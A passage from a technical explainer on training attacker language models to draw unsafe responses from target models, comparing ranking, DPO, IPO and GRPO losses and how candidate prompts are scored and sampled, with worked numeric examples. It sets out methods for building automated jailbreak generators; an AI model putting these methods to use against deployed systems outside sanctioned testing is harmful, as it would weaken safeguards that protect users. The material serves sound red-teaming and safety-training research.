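The attacker did worse without RQMF in their ablation, which is some evidence that they ran the intended version. It isn't conclusive, because they measured success on ChatGPT, and training towards high similarity could have helped there if enough of their prompts had misled both models. Still, both models probably gave safe answers to most of the prompts where their responses were very similar, and it would be surprising if training on those prompts had helped. Anyone reimplementing the method should reverse the sign and then read a few of the top-ranked prompts, with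 the target's responses, before training.

### What happens once the order is right

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a hinge because its graph is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. A pair in the right order lies on the flat part, so it has no effect on the update. For a pair in the wrong order, the gradient with respect to the two mean log-likelihoods is the same however large the gap between them.

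The example above, with the sign corrected, shows where this leads. Suppose that in each step, every pair in the wrong order lowers the worse candidate's mean log-likelihood by 0.05 and raises the better one's by 0.05. (In a real model the candidates share weights, so their likelihoods can't move this independently.)

| Step | X | Y | Z | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.00 | −2.40 | −2.20 | 0.60 |
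| 1 | −2.10 | −2.35 | −2.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −2.20 | −2.30 | −2.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.10 | 0 |

After three steps the loss is zero, so the ranking term has no further effect. X and Y are now exactly tied, although Y has a much higher score. The average token probability (the geometric mean) of Z, the prompt that the developer most wants the attacker to learn from, has risen only from about 11% to about 12%.

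A margin would keep the loss above zero for longer. Yuan and colleagues based their loss on one for summarisation models, which requires the better candidate to lead by a fixed amount for each place between the two in the ranking. With a margin of 0.3 per place, the last row of the table would still have a loss of 0.9. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because their results were good without it and tuning it takes time. RQMF doesn't have a margin either.

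A larger problem is that the ranking loss depends only on differences between likelihoods. If X, Y and Z had mean log-likelihoods of −9.0, −8.5 and −8.0, the loss would also be zero, but the attacker would give the average token of the best candidate a probability of about 0.03%. The attacker could therefore rank the candidates perfectly while making all three very unlikely, and it would then generate something else, quite possibly gibberish. The fine-tuning term prevents this because it falls only when the top candidate becomes more likely in absolute terms. It also continues to train the attacker after the order is right. Xu and colleagues use the same term to train the attacker to continue truncated prompts, which is meant to make its output more varied.

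Neither paper reports a run with the ranking loss alone, so the case for the fine-tuning term rests mainly on this reasoning. The closest evidence comes from preliminary experiments in which Yuan and colleagues multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and by 100. Both settings gave worse results than equal weights.

The hinge loss also does not depend on how far apart the ranking scores are. A pair with similarities of 0.30 and 0.31 counts as much as a pair with 0.30 and 0.90. A developer could drop pairs whose scores are too close, as the Commonwealth Bank's system does with whole groups, or weight each pair by the difference between its scores.

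### Too few candidates to rank

A context with $K$ candidates has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Xu and colleagues set a minimum of three candidates, which would give three pairs, but the contexts in their training run had one to three candidates each and so gave zero, one or three pairs. Yuan and colleagues had six responses per query in most of their runs, which gives 15 pairs.

Xu and colleagues don't say what share of contexts have one, two or three candidates. If the three were equally common, a third of the contexts would have no pairs to rank, and the average would be 1.33 pairs per context. If the attacker's initial order were also random, a context with two candidates would have zero ranking loss half the time, and one with three candidates a sixth of the time. Including the contexts with a single candidate, about 56% of all contexts would contribute nothing to the ranking loss even at the start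 of training.

A context with one candidate still contributes to the fine-tuning loss. Its only prompt is also its highest-scoring one, so the attacker learns to imitate it however harmless the target's response was. Yuan and colleagues point out that RRHF with one response per query is ordinary fine-tuning, and the same applies here. With the equal split above, a third of the contexts would train the attacker on a prompt that was not compared with any other, and another third on the higher-scoring of two prompts.

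This may be the easiest weakness to fix. A developer can leave out contexts with fewer than three candidates or write more candidates for them. Each new prompt requires one more response from the target and one more reference answer.

### Weighting the two terms

RRHF simply adds its two losses. Xu and colleagues instead minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta L_{\text{RQMF}} - \log(\alpha\beta),$$

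and describe $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as dynamic weights that both start at 1. They don't explain how the weights change. The logarithm suggests that the optimiser adjusts them along with the attacker's own weights, since it would have no purpose if they were fixed.

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, had introduced an objective of this kind for a vision model that learned several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. If the weights in a plain weighted sum are learned, the quickest way to reduce the total is to shrink them towards zero. The logarithm adds a penalty that grows as the weights shrink. Xu and colleagues don't cite this work, so the connection is inferred from the form of the objective. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical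 Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, give a version that divides each loss by a learned number $\sigma$ and adds $\log \sigma$. Replacing $1/\sigma$ with $\alpha$ for one loss and $\beta$ for the other produces exactly the objective above.

Xu and colleagues don't work out which weights minimise their objective, but the derivation is short. Hold the two losses fixed and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

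$$L_{\text{SFT}} - \frac{1}{\alpha} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha = \frac{1}{L_{\text{SFT}}}, \qquad L_{\text{RQMF}} - \frac{1}{\beta} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta = \frac{1}{L_{\text{RQMF}}}.$$

Kirchdorfer and colleagues also find that the best weight for each of their own losses is the inverse of that loss. Substituting these weights into the objective here gives $2 + \log L_{\text{SFT}} + \log L_{\text{RQMF}}$.

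Multiplying either loss by a constant only adds a constant to this expression, so the scale of each loss no longer affects training. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this property for this type of weighting in general. Scale matters in RQMF because the printed fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens, while the ranking loss uses means. If Z in the example has 20 tokens, its fine-tuning loss is 44, while the ranking loss is 0.6. With both weights at 1, the fine-tuning term pulls Z's mean log-likelihood upwards 20 times as hard as the one misordered pair that involves Z. With the best weights ($\alpha$ about 0.023 and $\beta$ about 1.67), the ranking term pulls almost four times as hard as the fine-tuning term. The balance between the two therefore depends heavily on how far the weights moved from 1, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

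The other consequence is a flaw: the best $\beta$ grows without limit as the ranking loss shrinks. It is 1.67 when the loss is 0.6, about 17 when the loss is 0.06, and about 170 when the loss is 0.006. When the loss is exactly zero, there is no best value, because the optimiser can always reduce the objective by raising $\beta$.

This is unlikely to come up in the vision tasks Kendall and colleagues had in mind, where noisy data keep the losses above zero, but a hinge loss routinely reaches zero. Xu and colleagues trained with a batch size of 8. If that means eight contexts, and nine contexts in ten have nothing left to correct, then 43% of batches have a ranking loss of exactly zero, and each of them increases $\beta$. A large $\beta$ does no harm in those batches, since it multiplies zero. But in the next batch with a misordered pair, the attacker gets a much larger update than intended,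 possibly because of a pair whose order was just noise.

It's not clear that this ever happened in TroubleLLM's training, which lasted only two epochs (passes through the data). Xu and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with default settings. If it also updated $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the default learning rate was the usual 0.001, each step would have changed a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, and $\beta$ would have needed about 1,000 steps to go from 1 to 2. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that weights learned this way can adjust very slowly. In one of their experiments, the effect of a poor starting value lasted about 100 epochs, a quarter of the run. So $\beta$ may well have stayed fairly close to 1, in which case RQMF was close to RRHF's plain sum.

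A longer run would be riskier, and Yuan and colleagues' results with ranking weights of 10 and 100 suggest that a rising $\beta$ would make the attacker worse. Kirchdorfer and colleagues keep their weights bounded by passing the inverse losses through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1, but that wouldn't help much here. With a temperature of 20, which worked well in one of their tests, and a fine-tuning loss of 44, a ranking loss of 0.01 would receive over 99% of the weight. The fine-tuning term would have almost no weight just when the attacker had little left to learn from ranking. Capping $\beta$, or fixing both weights after a few trial runs, would be simpler and probably safer.

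## Training on preference pairs and on group-relative rewards

RQMF's hinge loss stops correcting a pair once the better prompt's score equals the worse one's. Several later attackers are trained with other losses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) use preference pairs, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses a group of candidates at once.

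### Direct Preference Optimization

The usual goal of reinforcement learning for an attacker, as *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) writes it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a prompt, based on a judge's verdict, and $p_\theta$ is the attacker in training. The frozen reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a copy of the attacker from before training, and has nothing to do with the reference answers in TroubleLLM. The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has moved from that copy. A larger $\beta$ makes moving away more expensive. (RQMF has an unrelated weight with the same name.)

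Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue this goal without reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the best attacker under the objective above has a known form:

$$p^*(q \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(q \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,q)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible prompt, which nobody can compute. But solving for the reward gives

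$$r(c,q) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(q \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(q \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c),$$

and the last term is the same for all candidates written for one context, so it cancels when two of them are compared. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one candidate beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

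For a preference pair with winner $q^+$ and loser $q^-$, let $h$ be the amount by which training has moved the attacker towards the winner:

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(q^+ \mid c)}{p_\theta(q^- \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(q^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(q^- \mid c)}.$$

The DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h).$$

At the start of training the attacker and the reference model are identical, so $h = 0$ and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Each update raises the log-likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. This factor starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the attacker shifts towards the loser, and falls towards zero, without reaching it, as the attacker shifts towards the winner. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

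DPO also uses the log-likelihood of the whole prompt, whereas the hinge loss in RQMF uses the mean per token. In addition, DPO measures change relative to the reference model, while the hinge loss compares only the attacker's current likelihoods for the two prompts. If the attacker starts out ranking a pair in the wrong order, the DPO loss for that pair can therefore be fairly low while the order is still wrong.

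### Identity Preference Optimization

A judge that marks each response only once creates a problem for DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a prompt that always beats another must have an infinitely higher reward. When a pair appears only once in the data, one prompt has won every recorded comparison, even if the other would win one in five. DPO therefore keeps widening the reward gap between them for as long as training lasts, whatever the value of $\beta$.

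Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO to fix this. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, so an update widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one.

The simplest example in "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" has two options that the reference model picks equally often, one of which always wins the comparison. At its optimum, DPO picks the winner 100% of the time at any $\beta$. IPO picks it 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, so the developer can use $\beta$ to control how far the model moves from the reference. The paper also reports running both losses for 18,000 steps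 on three options, with each pair compared once. In every DPO run, the model ended up choosing only the overall winner.

These were toy problems, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. They also mention that developers can limit the damage by stopping training early. An attacker trained on each pair only once or twice is unlikely to approach an infinite gap, so IPO's advantage is probably smaller in a short run.

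*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that an IPO loss of zero leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favours the loser by more than the target. Suppose the target is 5, and the winner starts with a log-likelihood of −60 and the loser with −50. If training moves them to −57 and −52, the gap has changed by 5 and the loss is zero, but the attacker is still about 150 times as likely to write the loser as the winner. RQMF's hinge would keep correcting this pair if the two prompts had the same length.

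DPO and IPO also share a weakness with RQMF's ranking loss. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, they control the ratio between two likelihoods but not how far each one drifts from the reference model. If both prompts start at a log-likelihood of −60 and end at −63 and −68, the IPO loss is again zero, but the attacker has become 20 times less likely to write the preferred prompt. Neither loss includes a term like RQMF's fine-tuning term, although a developer could add one.

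### How hard each loss pushes, and what a wrong label does

The table compares the three losses on one pair, assuming both prompts have the same length and the same likelihood under the reference model. Each entry gives the strength of the push towards the winner as a percentage of the push at a gap of −10, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Gap ($h$) | RQMF hinge | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
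| −2 | 100% | 75% | 47% |
| 2 | 0% | 62% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 37% | −33% |
| 30 | 0% | 6% | −167% |

Suppose the judge labelled the worse prompt as the winner, and the attacker has already learned to prefer the better one by 10. This is the first row of the table, where DPO and IPO push harder than in any other row. Both losses concentrate on pairs where the attacker disagrees with the label, and an attacker that has learned well will disagree mostly with wrong labels. DPO's weight has a ceiling, while IPO's push grows with the size of the disagreement. But IPO stops once the false winner leads by 5 and the hinge stops at a tie, whereas DPO keeps pushing however large the false winner's lead becomes.

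The picture changes if the same comparison comes up many times and the judge is right in 80% of cases. Minimising the average loss gives a different gap for each method:

- DPO settles where $\beta h = \log(0.8/0.2)$, which is a gap of about 14 in favour of the better prompt.
- IPO settles at $(2 \times 0.8 - 1) \times 5 = 3$.
- The hinge settles at zero. Any lead for the better prompt costs something on the 20% of wrong labels and gains nothing on the other 80%, so the attacker ends up indifferent. The result would be the same if the judge were right 99% of the time.

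Exact repeats are rare in attack data, but similar prompts affect the same weights in the attacker, so something like this averaging probably happens across them. This is a reason to avoid a hinge loss without a margin when the judge is noisy.

### SEAS: a successful prompt against a failed one

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the Chinese company Meituan, built the preference pairs for *SEAS* in the most direct way. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 16,000 adversarial prompts, each sorted into one of 14 types, which cover both the subject of the risk and the style of attack. The model saw a few prompts of one type and learned to write another of the same type.

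Each round of training then goes as follows.

1. The developers make 5,000 contexts, each consisting of three prompts of one type from the training data.
2. The attacker writes five new prompts for each context.
3. The target responds to every prompt five times, which gives 125,000 responses.
4. Llama Guard 2 marks each response as safe or unsafe.
5. A prompt that drew an unsafe response becomes the winner of a pair, and a prompt from the same context that didn't becomes the loser.
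6. The attacker trains on the pairs with DPO.

This produced about 4,800 pairs per round, or slightly less than one per context. A context with two successful prompts and three failures could supply six pairs, so SEAS uses only a small part of the available comparisons. It also treats all successes alike, so a prompt that drew a mildly rude answer counts as much as one that drew something dangerous.

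Because the target's responses are random, the weaker prompt will win some pairs even if Llama Guard makes no errors. Suppose prompt A draws an unsafe response 30% of the time and prompt B 20% of the time. With one response each, B would win 37% of the pairs they form. If a developer samples five responses per prompt and counts a prompt as successful when at least one is unsafe, B would still win 29%. Comparing the number of unsafe responses out of five would preserve more information than a yes-or-no label.

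SEAS uses the attacker from the previous round as the reference model, not the original attacker, which loosens the restraint on drift. If the gap for some type of prompt widens by 10 in each of three rounds, it widens by 30 in total, but the third round's loss reflects only the last 10. A fixed reference model would restrain the attacker more each round. Some freedom to drift is useful because the target also learns between rounds and old attacks stop working. For the same reason, Diao and colleagues have to collect new pairs in every round, so their training is offline within a round and online from one round to the next.

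### ASTPrompter: ranking two continuations as training goes on

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) moved the whole process online. It draws on adaptive stress testing, a technique for finding failures that are likely to happen in normal use of systems such as self-driving cars. In this framework, a bizarre string of characters that makes a model produce abuse is of limited interest, because no ordinary user would type it. Most of the target models had no safety training after pretraining and continued a text rather than answering a question.

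The reward combines two measures of unsafeness with a measure of how natural the prompt is. For a conversation so far $c$, a candidate $q$ and the target's response $y$,

$$R = \alpha\, u(y) + \zeta\, u(q, y) + \gamma\, \frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(q \mid c)}{|q|}.$$

The function $u$ is the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to "unsafe". The first term scores the response, and the second scores the prompt and response together to catch pairs that are harmful only in combination. The third is the mean log-likelihood of the prompt's tokens under the target, so prompts that the target is more likely to generate score higher.

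The second term also rises if the attacker writes the unsafe part and the target gives a bland reply. Hardy and colleagues list profanity among the strategies their attacker learned. This term would encourage profanity, but profanity may also have provoked the target.

The trade-off between the two goals depends on $\gamma$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are both 0.5, and the attacker has written two candidates. The values in the next table are invented.

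| Candidate | $u(y)$ | $u(q,y)$ | Mean log-likelihood | Reward with $\gamma = 0.25$ | Reward with $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but effective | 0.90 | 0.95 | −6 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| Natural, less effective | 0.40 | 0.50 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the setting behind their main results, the natural prompt wins the pair. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the odd one does.

#### The loop

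Training starts from an ordinary Reddit conversation that Llama Guard rates as safe. The attacker samples two continuations, the target responds to each, and the reward ranks the two continuations. Both branches then become starting points for another turn, up to a depth of three. One opening yields one pair on the first turn, two on the second and four on the third. These seven pairs require 14 responses from the target. The attacker trains on them with IPO and then samples new pairs with its updated weights.

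Hardy and colleagues train online because a dataset collected beforehand can't reflect how the target reacts as the attacker improves, and because collecting one requires the developer to already know which prompts cause trouble. Their own training still uses some such knowledge, since they describe the attacker as weakly supervised on RealToxicityPrompts, an existing dataset of text openings. They set the probability of this supervision to 0.5.

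If both responses are safe, the first two terms of the reward are close to zero and the third, likelihood, decides the pair. This must happen often early in training. If each continuation had an independent 5% chance of drawing an unsafe response, likelihood alone would effectively decide about 90% of pairs, and the attacker would mostly be learning to write natural text. That is part of the aim, and every pair still gives it something to learn from. But winning a pair in ASTPrompter is much weaker evidence of danger than in SEAS, where the winner must have drawn an unsafe response.

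#### The choice of IPO

Hardy and colleagues say they chose IPO because DPO assumes that one objective explains the rankings, whereas their reward has several. This isn't very convincing, because the reward adds its terms into a single number, and rankings by a single number are always consistent. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument about overfitting is a better reason to use IPO, since a fixed formula ranks each pair once and the observed preference is always 100%.

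Even so, the choice between IPO and DPO may not have mattered much. Hardy and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which gives IPO a target gap of 50. Pairs with gaps of −10 and 10 then get pushes proportional to 60 and 40. DPO with the same $\beta$ would give them weights of 0.52 and 0.48. With either loss, nearly every pair gets a similar push whether or not the attacker already ranks it correctly. The two losses would differ substantially only once gaps reached several tens, and online training uses each pair too briefly for such large gaps to be common.

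### Group Relative Policy Optimization

GRPO drops pairs and uses the rewards themselves. It began as a cheaper alternative to PPO for training models on mathematics. In place of PPO's value model, GRPO samples a group of $G$ candidates for the same context and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each candidate's advantage over that baseline is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

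Take a group of eight candidates of which two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (These figures divide by eight in computing the variance. Some software divides by seven, which gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the signal depends on this convention.)

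The attacker then raises the log-likelihood of every token in a prompt with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. The full objective is

$$J = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|q_i|} \sum_t \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote the prompt. Clipping limits the size of each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token in a successful prompt has become 20% more probable, raising it further earns nothing until the next batch. The frozen reference model appears only in the last term, where it limits drift in general. Unlike in DPO and IPO, it plays no part in comparing the candidates.

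#### Two reward levels amount to a ranking

A little algebra connects this to preference pairs. The difference between a reward and the group mean is the average of its differences from every reward in the group, so

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G \cdot \text{std}} \sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_i - r_j).$$

In the group of eight, each success beats six failures and ties with the other success. Each of those six wins contributes $1/(8 \times 0.433) = 0.289$, so a success has an advantage of 1.73. Each failure loses two comparisons, so its advantage is −0.58. GRPO with two reward levels is therefore equivalent to ranking all successes above all failures, with the 12 resulting pairs weighted equally. The specific reward values don't affect the advantages, so a developer could use 100 and −3 in place of 1 and 0.

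What does matter is how many candidates succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets the strongest reinforcement, which suits red teaming because a prompt that works where seven others failed is usually the most informative. As the attacker masters a context, each success is reinforced less. Reinforcement also shrinks with progress in DPO, but there it depends on the gap within an old pair rather than the success rate in fresh samples. A lone false positive from the judge also gets +2.65. Against a well-defended target, where real successes are rare, a large share of lone "successes" may be judge errors.

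#### Uniform groups

If all eight candidates fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The group still requires eight responses and eight judgments, but it provides no training signal about which prompts work.

*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, says the normalisation keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. This is true for a group with one success but not for a group with none. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 66% of groups of eight contain no successes. At a 1% chance, 92% of groups of eight contain none, as do 53% of groups of 64. Larger groups are still common, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per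 prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on a candidate's peers.

More reward levels can break ties among failures. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker with GRPO on the three reward levels described earlier (1.0, 0 and −0.2). In a group with two successes, five well-formed failures and one malformed output, the advantages are +1.71, −0.50 and −0.94, so training still mainly reinforces the successes. But in a group with seven well-formed failures and one malformed output, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation makes a difference of 0.2 count as much as a difference of 1 would. All seven failed attacks become more likely because they were properly formatted.

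Classifier probabilities are more troublesome because they almost never tie exactly. If seven responses score 0.010 and one scores 0.012, the prompt that produced the 0.012 gets the same +2.65 advantage as a real breakthrough would. This is a good reason to drop near-uniform groups, as the Commonwealth Bank's system does.

Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a proposal to do this and notes that it reduces the weight of questions on which only a few attempts were correct. In groups of eight, measuring weight by the sum of absolute advantages, a group with one success has 66% of the weight of a group with four when the developer divides by the standard deviation, and 44% when the developer doesn't. This is a real drawback in red teaming, where the contexts in which one prompt in eight succeeds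 are often the ones a developer cares about most. For yes-or-no rewards, filtering out near-uniform groups and keeping the division seems better.

Length can also distort the update. *OR Else* mentions Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in the method that can favour longer and longer responses. One likely source of the bias is the division by $|q_i|$ in the objective. Each token in a failed prompt of 100 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a failed prompt of ten tokens, so an attacker that mostly fails may gradually produce longer failed prompts.

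### What an order discards and what it protects against

With graded scores, the terms $r_i - r_j$ differ in size, so GRPO uses the gaps between candidates as well as their order. Whether this is an improvement depends on the scorer. The gaps are more useful when the scores are spread roughly in line with how bad the responses were than when they come from a classifier that gives nearly everything unsafe a score close to 1.

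| Candidate | First scorer | Advantage | Second scorer | Advantage | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.57 | 0.99 | +0.61 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.98 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.39 | 0.97 | +0.54 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.18 | 0.30 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

Both scorers rank the prompts in the same order. With the first scorer, the attacker learns mainly to imitate A, which drew by far the worst response. With the second, it learns to imitate A, B and C about equally and to avoid D. The last column shows the result of replacing each score with its rank before computing the advantage. The result no longer depends on the scorer's scale, but A loses part of the lead it deserved under the first scorer.

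Even without ranks, adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Uneven distortions, such as the crowding near 1 in the table, still affect them. These are quite likely with safety classifiers, whose probabilities are often close to 0 or 1.

A ranking doesn't record how unsafe each response was. DPO therefore treats a pair with a dangerous response and a flat refusal the same as a pair with a curt refusal and a polite one. SEAS avoids the second kind of pair by requiring one response to be unsafe. A developer who trusts the size of the scorer's score differences could set IPO's target margin for each pair in proportion to the difference.

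GRPO uses raw scores but recovers only some of this information, because it normalises each group separately. A group with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 produces the same advantages as one with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. The attacker learns which candidate drew the worst response in each context and by what share of the spread, but not that one context produced a real failure and the other produced three refusals. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves that difference, because the second group's advantages are then ten times as large. Dividing helps the attacker learn from rare successes when rewards are yes-or-no, but it discards useful information when they are graded, so a developer who switches between the two should reconsider it.

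## Where the candidate prompts come from and how they are kept varied

A ranking loss only compares the prompts in the candidate set, so what the attacker model learns depends a lot on where those prompts come from. Some developers rank prompts from an existing collection, and others rank prompts the attacker has just written. In both cases most candidates fail, and an attacker that learns from its own few successes tends to keep writing similar prompts.

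### Existing prompts and the attacker's own

TroubleLLM ranks existing prompts, which Xu and colleagues took from SafetyPrompts and built the contexts around. For a topic context, they sampled two prompts on the same topic, put one into the instruction as an example of style, and trained the attacker to write the other. They did the same with pairs that use the same style of attack. For a keyword context, they extracted a prompt's distinctive words and trained the attacker to write a sentence containing them. Two prompts rarely share the same distinctive words, which may be why some contexts had only one candidate. As they describe the method, BELLE never responds to a prompt that the attacker wrote, so training gives no feedback on the attacker's own output.

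Offline ranking can show which known attacks work on a given target and what they have in common. It also takes little compute, because the developer scores each prompt once and can reuse the scores. But it can't find a failure if no collected prompt comes close to triggering it. The trained attacker may combine a familiar topic with an unfamiliar style, and training doesn't test whether the combination works. The scores also go out of date when the target changes.

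Online ranking can find attacks nobody has collected, and if the attacker drifts into harmless text, its scores fall. However, online ranking only covers prompts the attacker is already fairly likely to write. A prompt the attacker would write once in a million tries has less than a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 candidates, though a person might think of it immediately. This is a good reason to start from human prompts and then switch to online ranking, as SEAS does over successive rounds.

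Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University combined the two approaches in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026). Their attacker, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, first wrote 20,000 candidates for each of 14 safety policies, which are descriptions of categories such as hate speech or privacy violations. They scored the whole pool and then trained the attacker with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. The attacker thus generated its own candidates, but it didn't change while they collected them. After the target's safety training, they collected a fresh pool.

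### How many candidates a context needs

If each candidate has an independent probability $p$ of success, a group of $K$ candidates contains no success with probability

$$(1-p)^K.$$

If each prompt independently succeeds with probability $p = 2\%$, the chance that none succeeds is 94% for a group of three and 85% for a group of eight. GRPO with a yes-or-no reward gets no training signal from a group with no successes, but a rule that picks the top one of $K$ prompts still selects one.

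Suppose a developer can collect 2,400 responses and has a scorer that always ranks a real success first. Groups of three give 800 winners, of which about 47 are real successes. Groups of eight give 300 winners, of which about 45 are real. The larger groups find slightly fewer successes but reduce the number of false winners from about 753 to 255. The developer could remove false winners more directly by naming a winner only if its score passes a threshold, but this brings back the arbitrary cut-off that ranking was supposed to avoid.

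Even when every prompt in a group fails, the highest-scoring one can be informative if the score measures partial progress. If the target half-answers one prompt and refuses seven others, a variation on the first is probably the best thing to try next. Sampling the target's responses again and seeing whether the same candidate wins helps show whether the win was due to chance. Among three equally good candidates, the same one would win again only a third of the time. This check can detect random noise but not a biased scorer. In TroubleLLM, for example, an open-ended harmless question may win every time.

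In AUTO-RT, Liu and colleagues make failed prompts more informative by adding a second target, a copy of the original fine-tuned on harmful data to weaken its safeguards. A prompt scores 0 if the weakened copy responds safely, 1 if only the copy responds unsafely, and 2 if both models do. If 20% of prompts succeed against the copy, only 17% of groups of eight contain no success. The method relies on the two models failing in similar ways. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that failed against the copy mostly failed against the real target too, but they warn that weakening the copy too much produces irrelevant signals.

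*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows that the formula above is somewhat optimistic. Tava, at Microsoft, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker while training the target, Phi-4-mini, to refuse its attacks. In each update, the attacker wrote a group of 16 candidates for each of 96 harmful behaviours, and its reward depended only on success. Early in training, about 4.2% of candidates succeeded. If every candidate had the same chance, half the groups would have contained at least one success, but only 39% contained the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. Late in training, about 40% of candidates succeeded. Almost every group should then have been mixed, but only 89% were.

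The likely reason is that some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others. Because $(1-p)^K$ is a convex function of $p$, differences between contexts can only increase the share of groups without a success, for a given average success rate. If one context in ten has a 20% success rate and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but 92% of groups of eight contain no success instead of 85%. Extra candidates do not help in contexts with a success rate of zero, so a developer might do better to rewrite those contexts than to raise $K$ everywhere.

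### Why one response is weak evidence

A target's responses are random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a target, using a new random seed each time. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded in a substantial share of attempts. Judging an attack by a single response can therefore put it in the wrong group.

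Even with 50 attempts, the measured success rate of an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Two such attacks could differ by 15 points in measured success by chance alone.

With fewer attempts, the choice of rule matters a lot. The table shows how often a prompt would count as successful under three rules.

| True success rate | One response, unsafe | Five responses, at least one unsafe | Five responses, all unsafe |
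|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | Almost never |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | Almost always | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | Almost always | 77% |

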